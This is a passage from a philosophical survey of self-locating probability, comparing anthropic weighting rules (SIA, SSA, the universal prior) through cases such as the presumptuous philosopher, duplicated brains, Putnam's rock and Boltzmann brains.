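This comparison is weaker than it looks, because we can find out that some dice are loaded by rolling them, but nobody could discover that Center Indifference gives the wrong frequencies. Builes and Adlam agree that no evidence could favour one identical observer over another. Builes takes this as a reason for equal credence. Adlam points out that in ordinary cases we have reasons that happen to balance, while here there could be no reasons of any kind, so every list of credences is equally good.

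Builes also argues that unequal credences force people to disagree. If you are more confident of being the first copy than the second, your twin, who has the same evidence, is also more confident of being the first. Adlam replies that neither of you is making a mistake if rationality permits more than one answer. She assumes the conclusion she is defending, but Builes also assumes that there is only one rational answer.

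She also suspects that a list with one entry per consciousness gives consciousness a special role in physics. Her suspicion is more about which systems belong on the list than about how much weight each entry gets. One can't count the entries without deciding which systems to include.

### Analogies with ordinary chances

Elga's argument about Al depends on an analogy between the case where both men wake up and the coma case. When both wake up, each possible world contains two people Al could be, so part of his doubt is pure. In the coma case, each world contains only one, so his doubt is superficial and the coin's chance applies. Adlam accepts the 10% probability in the coma case but denies that it determines what Al should believe when both men are awake.

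Elga responds to doubts about the connection with a variant of the coma case. Both men wake up, and five minutes later the researchers put one of them into a coma. The man who stays awake has learned exactly what is supposed in the third claim. With no delay, this is the original coma case, and it's hard to see why his final credence should depend on the delay.

Adlam can accept the final credence and reject the rule that Al should reach it by conditioning, but this leads Al to bet badly. Suppose again that Al is 90% confident that he is Al. During the five minutes, a bookmaker offers both men a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar on heads, with a refund for whoever goes into the coma. By their present credences, this is fair. Afterwards, the man who is still awake gives heads 10% and sells his ticket back for 10 cents, so he loses 40 cents however the coin lands. If the 90% stands for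 how much more he cares about Al, he can consistently refuse to sell for less than 50 cents, but he is then betting at even odds on a coin that he believes has a 10% chance of heads.

Adlam considers another analogy, which Kelvin McQueen suggested to her. If you know that none of the observers you could be is a simulation, you can be certain that you aren't one. It seems to follow that if one in a thousand is a simulation, you should be almost certain that you aren't. Adlam replies that the certainty comes from a third-person claim, that your experiences are incompatible with being a simulation. A single simulation with your experiences makes this claim false, however many ordinary people there are. Her reply explains the certainty without a credence about location, but few people would agree that a 50% credence in being the one simulation is as reasonable as a credence of one in a thousand.

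### The cost of unequal weights

If all weightings are permissible, you may favour ordinary people over Boltzmann brains. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is attractive. Suppose good scientific methods support a cosmology in which most observers with your evidence are hallucinating. Under indifference, you have to either reject the cosmology or conclude that you are hallucinating. A bias against deceived observers lets you accept the cosmology and trust your senses.

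They test this bias with a thought experiment. On Monday there is one person, who is in a green room and dies that night. A fair coin is then tossed. If it lands heads, another person wakes up on Tuesday in a white room lit green, and he wrongly believes the room is green. If it lands tails, he wakes up in a room that really is green. Suppose a deceived person counts one tenth as much as an undeceived one.

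If the weights in each world add up to 1, the person on Monday has 10/11 of the weight in the heads world and 1/2 in the tails world. When she learns that it is Monday, she should then give heads a probability of 20/31, or about 65%, although nobody has tossed the coin yet.

She can avoid this with a device that Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell introduced in their work on multiple universes. They give each world a *null centre*, which stands for the possibility that the world is actual and you don't exist. Monday's person then gets 1/4 in both worlds, so on Monday heads has a probability of 1/2. The 9/40 that the deceived person loses goes to the null centre of the heads world. One can therefore favour some observers over others and still respect the chances of future events, as long as the observers' weights don't have to add up to the same total in every world.

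Giving deceived observers less weight also lets you become more confident that the lighting is normal just by opening your eyes. Your eyes are closed, you know that you will see a red wall when you open them, and there is a 1% chance that the redness comes from trick lighting. Nobody with closed eyes is deceived yet. When you open them, the person under the trick lighting is deceived and loses nine tenths of her weight, so your credence in a trick falls to about 0.1%, as you knew it would. Dogramaci and colleagues also find it hard to define "deceived" without circularity. If it means that an observer's rational beliefs are inaccurate, one needs to know which beliefs are rational before assigning the weights.

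Adlam can avoid these results by not letting the weights affect credences about worlds. She defends a version of the *relevance-limiting thesis*, on which learning only which observer you are in a world should not change your credence about which world is actual. In the case where heads creates one person and tails creates two, your credence in heads is 1/2 both before and after you learn that you are in room 1. Since Barlow's result all but rules out this pair of values under ordinary conditioning, Adlam proposes assigning credences to worlds first, and then dividing each world's credence among its candidates in any way you like.

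### Testing a theory without weights

This separation may leave too little evidence for science. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, begin with an example in which you and 20 friends have booked all 21 rooms of a hotel. You can't remember whether the brochure said that 20 of the rooms are red or that only one is. You pick a room at random and it is red. The fact that you have a red room favours the mostly red hotel by 20 to 1, but the fact that somebody has one favours neither, because it was certain either way.

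Adlam can agree about the hotel, since choosing rooms is a physical process and your friends can describe you without the word "I". A second case by Dorr and Arntzenius is harder for her. Two theories predict a vast but finite population. One says a physical constant is 34.31, the other that it is 34.59. Many observers measure it, not always accurately. Under the first theory about one in 20 gets 34.31, and under the second about one in 1,000. You get 34.31, which seems to favour the first theory by 50 to 1.

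If the population is small enough for your memories to be unique, Adlam can again agree. In a larger population, she faces the problem that freak observers pose for Neal's rule, because somebody with your memories measures 34.31 under either theory. Dorr and Arntzenius call the result a disastrous scepticism, because no measurement could help us choose between such theories.

A reasoner without a weighting can still reject a theory on which nobody would have their data, and can still prefer simpler theories. Adlam accepts that such a reasoner can do no more than this, and holds that credences of pure location have no place in testing theories, including the many-worlds interpretation. A later section discusses her work with Jacob Barandes on that interpretation. Dorr and Arntzenius assume that some priors are more reasonable than others, so they haven't proved her wrong. But if cosmologists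 are right to compare theories of this kind by their data, some weightings must be better than others.

### Choosing a policy

Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*, which he adopted after giving up UDASSA, lets an agent that doesn't know where it is choose how to act without credences about its location. The agent compares policies, each of which lists an action for every input it could receive. For each policy, it works out what would happen in each world if everything that runs its decision procedure followed that policy. It weights the results by its initial credences in the worlds and picks the best policy. When it receives an input, it takes the action the policy lists for that input but doesn't change its credences.

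Stuart Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* applies a similar idea to copies. An agent finds all the decisions linked to its own, such as those of its exact copies, and chooses as if it controlled them all. Tomasik came to a similar view in 2015, when he added an ending to *Anthropics without Reference Classes*. There he calls most of his earlier reasoning partly confused, and he now recommends thinking of yourself as all your copies at once.

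Take again the coin that creates one person on heads and two on tails, and suppose that the two are exact copies. Each can buy a ticket for x dollars that pays one dollar on tails. The copies think alike, so they all buy or all refuse. If they buy, the expected total winnings are

1/2 · (−x) + 1/2 · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive for any price below 2/3. The expected average winnings are

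1/2 · (−x) + 1/2 · (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

which is positive only below 1/2. At 60 cents, an agent who cares about the total buys and one who cares about the average refuses. Both give the coin a probability of 1/2, and neither has a credence about which copy it is.

The agents can also choose a separate line of the policy for people who have learned that they are in room 1. Only one person then buys, whichever way the coin lands:

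| What the agent cares about | Highest price, room unknown | Highest price, in room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total winnings | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Average winnings | 1/2 | 1/3 |

These prices equal the probabilities of tails under SIA in the first row and under SSA in the second. The agent no longer has to ask whom it could have been, but it still faces the choice of a reference class, because it has to decide whose winnings to include in the average. If the average includes two outsiders who never bet, the highest price with the room unknown rises from 1/2 to 3/5, which is SSA's probability of tails with two outsiders in the reference class.

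An agent that has credences about its location must not count its copies twice. If it has SIA's credence of 2/3 in tails, cares about the total, and also assumes that its choice determines both purchases, it will pay up to 80 cents per purchase. Buying at 75 cents loses an average of 12.5 cents per toss.

Policies also partly answer Dorr and Arntzenius. Suppose their two theories are equally probable and predict the same number of experimenters. Everyone who measures 34.31 can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the first theory is true. Fifty times as many people buy it under the first theory as under the second, so an agent that cares about all experimenters equally pays up to 50/51 of a dollar, or about 98 cents. It bets as though the measurement were strong evidence, although its credence in the theory is still 1/2. But an agent that cares only about the average winnings of those who measure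 34.31 pays no more than 50 cents. People who know what they want can use Armstrong and Dai's approach to decide how to bet, but a physicist can't use it to decide which theory to believe.

Dr Evil's choice of policy is easy if he cares only about the man on the moon. That man is safe, so Dr Evil should not surrender, even if there are millions of brains in vats. If he cares equally about Dup, he has to weigh his plans against the torture. If he wants only that *he* should escape torture, whoever he is, he hasn't yet said which outcomes he prefers, so the theory can't rank his policies.

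### What carries out the policy?

For some problems of selection, an agent with policies and preferences no longer needs a bridging rule. For example, Bob's brain and the larger system of his brain and his chair share one hand and buy one ticket, so an agent that adds up winnings doesn't have to decide whether they are one observer or two.

An agent still has to know how many tickets its policy will buy. In the earlier case, room 2 contains a computer simulation of a brain on tails. If the brain is yours, the computer carries out your policy, and you care about its winnings, you should pay up to 67 cents for a ticket. The limit is 50 cents if you don't care about its winnings, or if the computer only stores a recording of your brain and never buys anything. Your preferences can determine whether the computer's winnings count, but not whether it makes a decision or plays back a recording.

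The agent also still needs a way to translate between physical descriptions and observations or actions, so that it can predict where in a world of particles or voltages something will receive "red" and buy a ticket. The bridge transform is an attempt to derive part of that translation from a physical hypothesis.

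## How copies and physical makeup should count

If some weightings are better than others, we can compare them by what they imply about very large populations. Bostrom and Ćirković's *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* does this with the *presumptuous philosopher*, a thought experiment Bostrom devised as an objection to SIA. In 2100, physicists have only two candidates left for a theory of everything, T1 and T2. Both describe a finite world with the same density of observers, but T1's world has 10^24 observers and T2's larger world has 10^36. Theoretical considerations favour neither. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because T2 is already about a trillion times more likely than T1.

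The philosopher has applied SIA correctly. Every observer has weight 1, so the total weights are 10^24 and 10^36, and the odds are 10^12 to 1 for T2.

The physicist Ken Olum, who defends SIA, accepts this result for theories that start out equally probable, but he doubts that these theories would. If a stranger asks you for a dollar today and promises you ten tomorrow, you probably refuse. You also refuse if the stranger promises ten million, so your trust must fall at least as fast as the promised sum grows. Olum suggests that a theory may likewise lose probability in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. T2 would then start out a trillion times less probable than T1, and SIA would make the two equally probable.

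Bostrom and Ćirković reply that simplicity in science usually means few independent assumptions, not a small amount of matter, and that cosmologists are willing to propose enormous universes. They also change the story so that by 2200 the physicists have two new theories, T3 and T4. These agree about the size of the universe, but T4 has a trillion times as many observers per unit of volume. In both, civilisations are so rare that we should not expect to see another. Olum's prior gives the two theories equal weight, so SIA again favours T4 by a trillion to one.

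The philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 on T4 and loses. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, so his odds in favor of T4 only fall from 10^12 to 10^6, and he bets again. Bostrom and Ćirković think he is making a fool of himself. But their story assumes that T3 is true. If T4 were true, a trillion times as many philosophers would be making the same bet and winning it. SIA's supporters and critics disagree about whether that gives this philosopher any reason for confidence, so his loss doesn't settle the dispute.

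### What the other rules say

Under SSA, the weights in each theory add up to 1. If the reference class includes all observers and your data are equally common among them in both theories, SSA gives you no reason to prefer either theory. But if exactly one observer has your data in each theory, SSA favours T1 by a trillion to one while SIA is neutral, as in the Doomsday argument.

Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC) agrees with SSA here because its existence factor is proportional to the number of observers and its selection factor is one over that number, so the number cancels when the two are multiplied.

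Brewer and colleagues apply the same calculation to life in the universe. There are N suitable sites, life arises at each with probability θ, and conscious observers follow with probability φ. Alice has spent her life in a jail cell and knows nothing about astronomy. She spreads her credence in θ and in φ evenly over the powers of ten, down to some tiny value. If she conditions only on the existence of someone with her memories, as Neal recommends, the likelihood is Nθφε, and she becomes 99.9% certain that θ is above 0.001. She would infer from her own existence that the Milky Way almost certainly contains many planets with life. FIC gives a likelihood of

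ε · (1 − (1 − θφ)^N),

which hardly changes once θφ is well above 1/N. Alice then learns only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce at least one observer.

Under the universal prior, an observer's weight decreases with the length of the program needed to locate it. Suppose N observers each have a prefix-free location program of ℓ bits. The total weight N · 2^-ℓ can't exceed 1, so ℓ must be at least log₂ N. This is about 80 bits for the 10^24 observers in T1 and 120 bits for the 10^36 in T2. Each observer in T2 therefore needs about 40 more bits than one in T1, and has about a trillionth of the weight.

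If one in a billion observers has your data in each theory, T2 has a trillion times as many matches as T1, each with a trillionth of the weight, so the odds stay even. If each theory has only one match, the 40 bits still reduce the weight of T2's match to a trillionth of T1's, so the odds favour T1 by a trillion to one.

A program could also point to a place in space instead of giving a number on a list of observers. The total weight of the matches is then the number of matches divided by the number of places, which is the density of matches. This density is the same in T1 and T2, so the odds remain even. But T4 has the same number of places as T3 and a trillion times the density, so pointing to places favours T4 as strongly as SIA does.

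For theories that start out equally probable apart from Olum's adjustment, and in which the same fraction of observers has your data, the results are:

| Rule | T2 against T1 (larger universe) | T4 against T3 (denser universe) |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 10^12 to 1 | 10^12 to 1 |
| SIA with Olum's prior | even | 10^12 to 1 |
| SSA or FIC | even | even |
| Universal prior, numbered observers | even | even |
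| Universal prior, places in space | even | 10^12 to 1 |

Picking out observers by their location gives the same results as combining SIA with Olum's prior. The length of the coordinates needed to specify a location gives a reason to penalise size, which Bostrom and Ćirković said was missing, but it does not address their second story.

### Does a location cost log N bits?

In the first of two online posts about this problem, Charlie Steiner has the presumptuous philosopher tell an engineer to treat each theory as a collection of hypotheses, one for each copy of the engineer. The engineer uses Solomonoff induction and objects that naming copy number n takes about log₂ n bits, so that copy has a weight of only 1/n. The weights of a trillion copies add up to about 28, so a world with a trillion copies is only about 28 times as likely as a world with one.

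Steiner points out that multiplying both populations by a trillion reduces this ratio from 28 to about 2, although one theory still has a trillion times as many copies as the other. With Bostrom's populations of 10^24 and 10^36, the ratio would be about 1.5.

Commenters disputed the calculation. One pointed out that the numbers have to be prefix-free. Their weights then have a finite sum however many copies there are, so extra copies can raise a world's weight only by a bounded factor. Another commenter gave each of the trillion copies a 40-bit number and the single copy in the other world no number, so that the number of copies makes no difference. This commenter also objected that the order of numbering is arbitrary, so copy 1 shouldn't be likelier than copy 10 billion.

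A third reader doubted that the universe contains anything like a phone book of observers, and argued that the program only has to specify "my camera is here". Steiner asked in reply how few bits could specify this if "here" might be any of N places. Someone else added that, at constant density, three more bits of coordinates cover eight times the volume and so eight times as many observers, and that the number of bits needed to pick an observer from a numbered list grows at the same rate.

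Telling N places apart therefore takes at least log₂ N bits on average. The reader who gave every copy a 40-bit number assumed there was no soul magnetism, the extra weight of people who are easier to locate.

Steiner's second post, *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, tries to show that someone who counts bits can lose bets whatever happens. An experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to copy you, and later shoots one of the two copies, chosen in advance. After the coin toss, you need an extra bit to say which copy you are, so your credences are 1/2 that you weren't copied and 1/4 for each copy. Once one copy is dead, Steiner argues, the survivor no longer needs the bit, so "not copied" and "survivor" are equally likely. At these credences, you accept all three of the following deals, whose prizes are chocolate bars:

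| Deal | Not copied | Copy to be shot | Surviving copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before the shooting | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Second, before the shooting | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Third, after the shooting | −2 | none | +2.1 |
| Total | 0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

Nobody gains anything, and both copies lose.

A commenter answered that hypotheses in Solomonoff induction describe your whole history. When you find that you are alive, you rule out being the copy that died, but describing the survivor still takes an extra bit. You should then be 2/3 confident that you weren't copied, and you would refuse the third deal because it loses about 0.63 bars on average. Another commenter said that whether the extra bit is needed depends on how the program locates you. If it uses coordinates, copying you adds a second place to point to without making either place harder to describe. You are then 2/3 confident from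 the start that you were copied, and you refuse the first deal.

Steiner later wondered whether a survivor known in advance is as easy to describe before the shooting as after it. If so, the losses come from changing location programs halfway through. The example gives a good reason to use the same programs throughout but doesn't determine which ones.

### One experience or two?

All these calculations assume that a trillion copies are a trillion candidates. Bostrom (2006) defends this assumption in *Quantity of experience*. He calls it *Duplication*, the thesis that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences. The opposite thesis, *Unification*, is that they have one experience with two physical bases.

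He gives three arguments for Duplication:

- Copying a brain in severe pain seems wrong because it would create more pain. Under Unification it would create none. If the universe is infinite and already contains every possible brain state, nobody could ever cause any pain.
- In such a universe, freak observers misread the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin when it is 2.7. Under Unification, each fully specific experience exists only once, so the correct reading is no more common than the mistaken one and gives no evidence about the temperature.
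- Unification implies that your brain could stop producing experience at 10:34 this evening because it had entered a state that some distant brain was in millions of years ago.

Arnold Zuboff, the one defender of Unification whom Bostrom found, imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons exchange them piece by piece. You never seem to move across the table, yet at the end all your original matter is on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two matching experiences throughout, whether we say the brains changed places or exchanged their matter.

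Tappenden (2017), in *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation*, argues that Unification is at least intelligible. He imagines many identical universes, each with an observer who looks at a measuring device, and treats all these observers as a single person called Hydra. Their bodies must have the same structure but need not be causally connected. The device Hydra sees is the set of all the devices, and it weighs one kilogram because each member of the set does. If a sealed box contains a duck in some universes and a rabbit in others, opening it splits Hydra into one person who sees a duck and another who sees a rabbit.

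Tappenden's version of Unification weakens Bostrom's second argument. He sets the probability of each of Hydra's possible futures equal to the proportion of her counterparts in it. If 999 in 1,000 of them read 2.7 kelvin, the probability of that reading is 0.999, although only two distinct experiences result. Bostrom's argument therefore works only against a version of Unification that gives every distinct experience equal weight. Because Tappenden weights experiences by the number of copies, he and Bostrom disagree less than their theses suggest.

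### When does one computer become two?

If Duplication is true, there must be some stage at which a second experience appears. Bostrom assumes that a suitable computer program has experiences and considers the wires of a computer running one:

1. A current flows through a wire.
2. Someone imagines a plane that divides the wire lengthwise. No current happens to cross it.
3. A thin insulating sheet replaces the imaginary plane.
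4. The two halves move far apart.

The same procedure can split every memory cell and logic gate, until two computers run the same program. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and step 4 only separates systems that were already independent, so Bostrom places the duplication at step 3. Before that step, current would have crossed the plane if something had blocked one half of the wire. Afterwards, each half would respond to a blockage on its own.

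Insulating the parts one at a time can make the second experience appear in fragments. Duplicating a large enough part of the circuit adds whatever experience that part could produce alone. A single logic gate does too little to have any experience, so duplicating one adds none.

It is harder to decide how to count a computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output with probability 0.99, and by luck an entire run contains no errors. The same sequence would certainly count as running the program if the gates were perfectly reliable, but it would be a coincidence if their outputs had nothing to do with their inputs. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience disappears at some exact level of reliability in between, so he suggests that its quantity falls gradually. A system could then have 0.85 of an experience that feels no different from a whole one. If a reliable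 computer sees red and an unreliable one sees blue with half the quantity of experience, weighting by quantity gives a 2/3 probability of seeing red.

This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it makes your probabilities depend on errors that never happened. The two computers may have gone through the same steps and differ only in what they would probably have done on another occasion. Bostrom also considers the view that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable computer ran the program. One would then still need a rule for how much weight to give an indeterminate candidate.

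Paul Christiano's application of the universal prior avoids any jump at step 3. A computer with wires two atoms thick contains two layers, and he argues that a description can point to either of them, so the computer already has twice the weight of one with a single layer. When the layers separate, the number of descriptions stays the same, and so does the total weight.

Suppose a computer with two-atom wires sees red and one with one-atom wires sees blue. The probability of red is then:

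| View | Before the thick computer splits | After it splits |
|---|---|---|
| Unification, with equal weight for each distinct experience | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bostrom's count of separate computers | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Christiano's count of descriptions | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Christiano's rule avoids the need to find the moment of splitting, but it implies that a simulated person should pay to move to thicker wires, even though the move wouldn't change how anything feels. Joe Carlsmith's objections to soul magnetism also apply here. He adds that philosophers accept vague boundaries in many other cases, so avoiding one is a weak reason to accept this implication.

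He also questions whether the number of descriptions grows with thickness. It does if the shortest program picks out groups of atoms, but not if it searches for computers or causal structures. Nobody has shown which kind of program is shorter. Until someone does, doubling the weight when the thickness doubles is a separate assumption, similar to Adlam's division of credence in proportion to body mass.

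### Does a rock have your experiences?

The wire example assumes we know which machine is running the program. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every finite program, at least if the program takes no input. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock's physical state changes slightly from moment to moment, so over the same period the rock passes through four different states, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If "A" means "r1 or r3" and "B" means "r2 or r4", the rock also passes through A, B, A, B.

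One can write such a mapping for any sequence, including a description of your brain activity over the past hour. John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the motion of its molecules had the right structure. If every mapping counted, every rock would be a candidate with your experience and every other experience, so a rule that gave all candidates equal weight could not predict anything.

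David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system runs a program only if it would also have followed the program in situations that didn't arise. Putnam's mapping covers one sequence and doesn't specify what the rock would have done from another starting state. Chalmers noted that his condition isn't enough, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial with many settings can meet it for simple programs without input. He therefore added that each component of the program's state must correspond to a separate part of the object, and that the parts must affect one another as the program specifies. Under these requirements, almost no rock would run a brain model with a billion interacting parts.

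Bostrom also needs a condition of this kind, since he holds that a mind is duplicated at the step that changes only what the wire would have done. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform includes another version. The rock would have gone through the same states if the program's outputs had been different, so its behaviour is no evidence that the world has run the program.

Another reply allows every mapping but gives longer ones less weight. Suppose your data are 1,000 bits without any pattern. A mapping from the rock to these data is a table that lists the right bit for each moment, so it takes about 1,000 bits. If a 100-bit rule is enough to extract all the data from your brain, and the two location programs are otherwise equally long, your brain has about 2^900 times the weight of the rock. Adding more rocks doesn't make up for this, because specifying one of them also takes bits.

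The rock contributes nothing because the table already contains all your data. A program can print the data without including a description of the rock.

This reply works well against long, artificial mappings, and it gives unclear cases a small weight, whereas Chalmers has to answer yes or no. But only someone who weights candidates by description length can use it. A user of SIA or SSA still has to decide whether the rock is an observer. The reply also doesn't help against short mappings that are wrong, such as one that reads Bob's red as blue.

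### Why aren't you a quark?

Giving less weight to observers with longer descriptions creates a problem. Carlsmith asks why, on this view, he isn't a quark. The world program already contains the language of physics, in which quarks may be easy to describe, whereas "the observations of the person at this place" involves concepts that physics doesn't use. A program that reads bits from a quark could therefore be much shorter than one that reads a human brain. If it were 200 bits shorter, the quark would start with 2^200 times the weight.

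The quark doesn't have your data, so conditioning on your data removes it. The quark then has no effect on your credence about which person you are, but it still matters for judging the rule. If the rule gave almost all its prior weight to data unlike yours, it predicted your data badly.

A supporter of the universal prior might infer from being a person that the programs that specify people must be shorter than they seem. Carlsmith objects that this revises the theory in response to its own failed prediction. He concedes that he may be asking too much, since SSA and SIA don't explain why anyone is an observer either. But they explicitly assume that one is selected from among observers. The universal prior is supposed to rely less on such assumptions, so the lack of an explanation is more awkward for it.

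Thick wires make the problem worse. If the program picks points or atoms at random, weight grows with the number of atoms, but such a program would nearly always return bits from outside a brain. With a program long enough to find brains, weight may no longer depend on how thick the wires are.

### Does physics already include the translation?

A functionalist may say that bridging laws, which link physical states to experiences, add nothing to physics. If seeing red just is being in a state with a certain role, a program that simulates Bob's brain also simulates his seeing red. The program needs no extra bits to specify his experience, because the experience follows logically from the physical facts. It is hard to see how laws that follow from physics could differ between Bob and Sally, so they would have to be the same for everyone.

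Opponents can reply that a program doesn't print everything its output implies. The output of a short program that prints the whole numbers determines which of them are prime, but printing only the primes takes more code. Similarly, a simulation of Bob's brain may determine what he sees, but printing the string 111 also requires instructions for finding the relevant states and writing them as bits.

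Both claims can be true, because the first is about which facts exist and the second is about the length of a program. If functionalism is true, someone who knows every physical fact may be unable to be wrong about which colours Bob experiences. But even a functionalist who uses the universal prior needs an extra rule to exclude the program that reads Bob's red as blue.

Chalmers holds a view between these two. He thinks that systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences, but that this is a law of nature additional to those of physics, since a silicon copy of a brain could logically lack experience. Bostrom's paper discusses Chalmers's argument for the law, in which surgeons replace a man's neurons one by one with chips that behave identically. If his experience faded along the way, he would at some stage see a murky pink while sincerely reporting bright red, and Chalmers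 finds it implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about his own experience. In Searle's version of the operation, the patient feels himself going blind and hears his own voice say that he sees red.

Bostrom adds a possibility that both overlook. The patient's red might stay equally bright while its quantity falls from 1 to 0, so he would notice no change. This removes one argument that the silicon brain has experience, though it doesn't show that the brain lacks it. It also means that someone who knows exactly which experience goes with each physical state may still not know how much that experience should count.

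This gives a way to sort the disagreements. If everyone agreed on the list of candidates and on what each experiences, Olum, Bostrom and Steiner's readers could still argue about a trillion extra observers, and Christiano and Carlsmith about thick wires, so those disputes concern weighting. The disputes about rocks and quarks would be over, because they concern selection. Whether Bob's brain state could go with an experience of blue is a question of translation. Whether duplicated brains are one candidate or two is a question of selection, but on Tappenden's version the number of brains is used as a weight.

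However, we can't settle weighting before the other questions. The presumptuous philosopher's odds of a trillion to one require all 10^36 inhabitants of T2 to be candidates. If all but 10^24 of them were recordings with no experience, SIA would give no reason to prefer T2.

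## Whether observation can decide between bridging rules

The presumptuous philosopher used a weighting to choose between theories before the physicists ran their experiment, but experiments may be able to test the weighting itself. Cosmologists often assume that humans are typical of some class of observers, which amounts to giving every member equal weight. In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) object that no observation supports this assumption and that it can lead to absurd conclusions.

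### Humans and Jovians

Hartle and Srednicki's example is a theory that predicts intelligent beings in the atmosphere of Jupiter. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Sean Carroll (2017) gives the theory a prior probability of 1/2 and supposes that, if it is true, there are 10^12 Jovians. Hartle and Srednicki put the human population at 6.57 billion. If you reason as though you were a random draw from all intelligent beings in the solar system, as SSA recommends for that reference class, your chance of being human is about 0.65% if there are Jovians and 100% if there aren't. Your credence in Jovians therefore falls from 50% to about 0.65% without anyone having looked for them on Jupiter.

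Hartle and Srednicki call this the *selection fallacy*, because it treats us as the result of a draw that never took place. If noticing that one is human were such a draw, the two of them could apply the factor of 0.65% twice, since both are human. They think one should instead ask how probable a theory T makes the known number of humans, H*, and add up the probabilities for every possible number of Jovians, J:

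P(D | T) = Σ_J P(H*, J | T)

If both theories predict the human population equally well, the credence in Jovians stays at 1/2.

Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, reach the same answer while treating humans as typical. They use SIA, which multiplies the odds in favour of Jovians by about 153, the ratio of the two total populations. This cancels the effect of the draw. They admit that SIA is controversial, and it also commits them to the presumptuous philosopher's bet.

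The physicist Don Page defends typicality differently. If the likelihood of our data is the chance that somebody has them, as in Neal's rule, no observation can count against a theory on which every possible observation occurs somewhere. In *Typicality Defended* (2007), Page therefore requires that the likelihoods a theory gives to all possible observations add up to 1. He agrees with Hartle and Srednicki that a theory isn't wrong merely because it makes us atypical.

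*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) disputes the claim that there are no data on typicality, arguing that anyone can compare their personal details with those of the world's population in a few minutes. This is a reasonable test of whether you are a typical human, because you can look up other people's data. The paper then uses a thought experiment to extend the result to observers on other worlds, for whom we have no data.

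### Testing a theory together with a weighting

In *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle propose testing assumptions about typicality like any other assumption. Suppose a theory T implies that exactly our data, D₀, occur at N places. The *xerographic distribution* ξ gives the probability ξ_A that we are at place A. It is a weighting whose weights add up to 1. The probability that we will observe q next is then

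P(q | T, ξ, D₀) = Σ_A ξ_A · P(q at A | T, D₀ at A).

For example, if our data occur at three places and q will follow at only one of them, equal weights give q a probability of 1/3.

Observations therefore test the pair (T, ξ), which Srednicki and Hartle call a framework. Bayes' theorem applies to pairs as it does to theories:

P(T, ξ | D) ∝ P(D | T, ξ) · P(T, ξ)

They recommend choosing the priors for the theory and the weighting independently and multiplying them, because a theory describes the whole universe and a weighting concerns only us. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) calls this independence a crucial assumption. Independence makes sense for a general rule such as "all observers count equally", but we can't list individual weights until the theory specifies which observers exist.

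In a simplified version of their red-and-blue model, a universe goes through ten cycles, each with one observer. On the first theory all ten cycles are red, and on the second only two are. You see red. If every observer has equal weight, the likelihood of seeing red is 1 on the first theory and 1/5 on the second. When the two theories are each paired with this weighting and start out equally probable, they end up with probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6. If only observers who see red have any weight, both likelihoods are 1 and the theories remain equally probable.

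You can also hold the theory fixed and compare weightings. Given the theory with two red cycles, seeing red favours the weighting restricted to red observers by 5 to 1. Srednicki and Hartle note that this success is trivial. The weighting includes only observers who have the data you already have, so those data can't count against it. To test it, you need a prediction about something you haven't yet seen.

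Physicists make such predictions in every laboratory, usually without mentioning a weighting. If the universe is large enough, some laboratories that measure a constant repeatedly get the wrong value by chance. Physicists who assume that their laboratory is typical expect the next measurement to agree with the previous ones. If it does, Srednicki and Hartle count this as support for both the measured value and the assumption of typicality.

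### Boltzmann brains

In 1896 Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the universe might be in thermal equilibrium, a state of maximum disorder, and that we live in a region that random motion has temporarily put in order. Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that small fluctuations of this kind are far more common than large ones, so on Boltzmann's hypothesis a universe with mathematical physicists in it should be as disordered as their existence allows. Taken to its limit, this argument leads to Boltzmann brains, which are brains formed by random fluctuations with nothing around them except what they need to think.

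Carroll estimates how common such brains would be. The probability of a fluctuation decreases exponentially with the amount by which it lowers the entropy. For a brain with 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, this amount is about 10^66, so brains form at a rate of about e^(−10^66), a number so small that the choice of units makes no difference. A universe that lasts only about as long as ours has so far will almost certainly contain none. One that lasts e^(10^122) seconds will contain about e^(10^122) of them, compared with at most 10^124 ordinary observers. The standard cosmological model may describe such a long-lived universe. That universe could still avoid the problem if its empty space decays before the brains form, or settles into a quantum state in which nothing fluctuates.

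You can't rule out being a fluctuation by checking that you have arms and a telescope. In a universe that lasts long enough, there are also fluctuations with arms, telescopes and exactly your memories. The difference is in what happens next, because the surroundings of a fluctuated observer almost always dissolve into disorder. Three pairs of a theory and a weighting then make these predictions:

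| Universe | Weighting among observers with your data | Chance that your next observation is orderly |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | All equal | Nearly 1 |
| Long-lived | All equal | Nearly 0 |
| Long-lived | Only ordinary observers count | Nearly 1 |

If you look again and everything is still in order, this counts against the combination of a long-lived universe and equal weights, but it doesn't determine which of the two to give up. Srednicki and Hartle would keep the theory of a long-lived universe if it is otherwise good, and assume that we are atypical. They argue that successful predictions then support this assumption.

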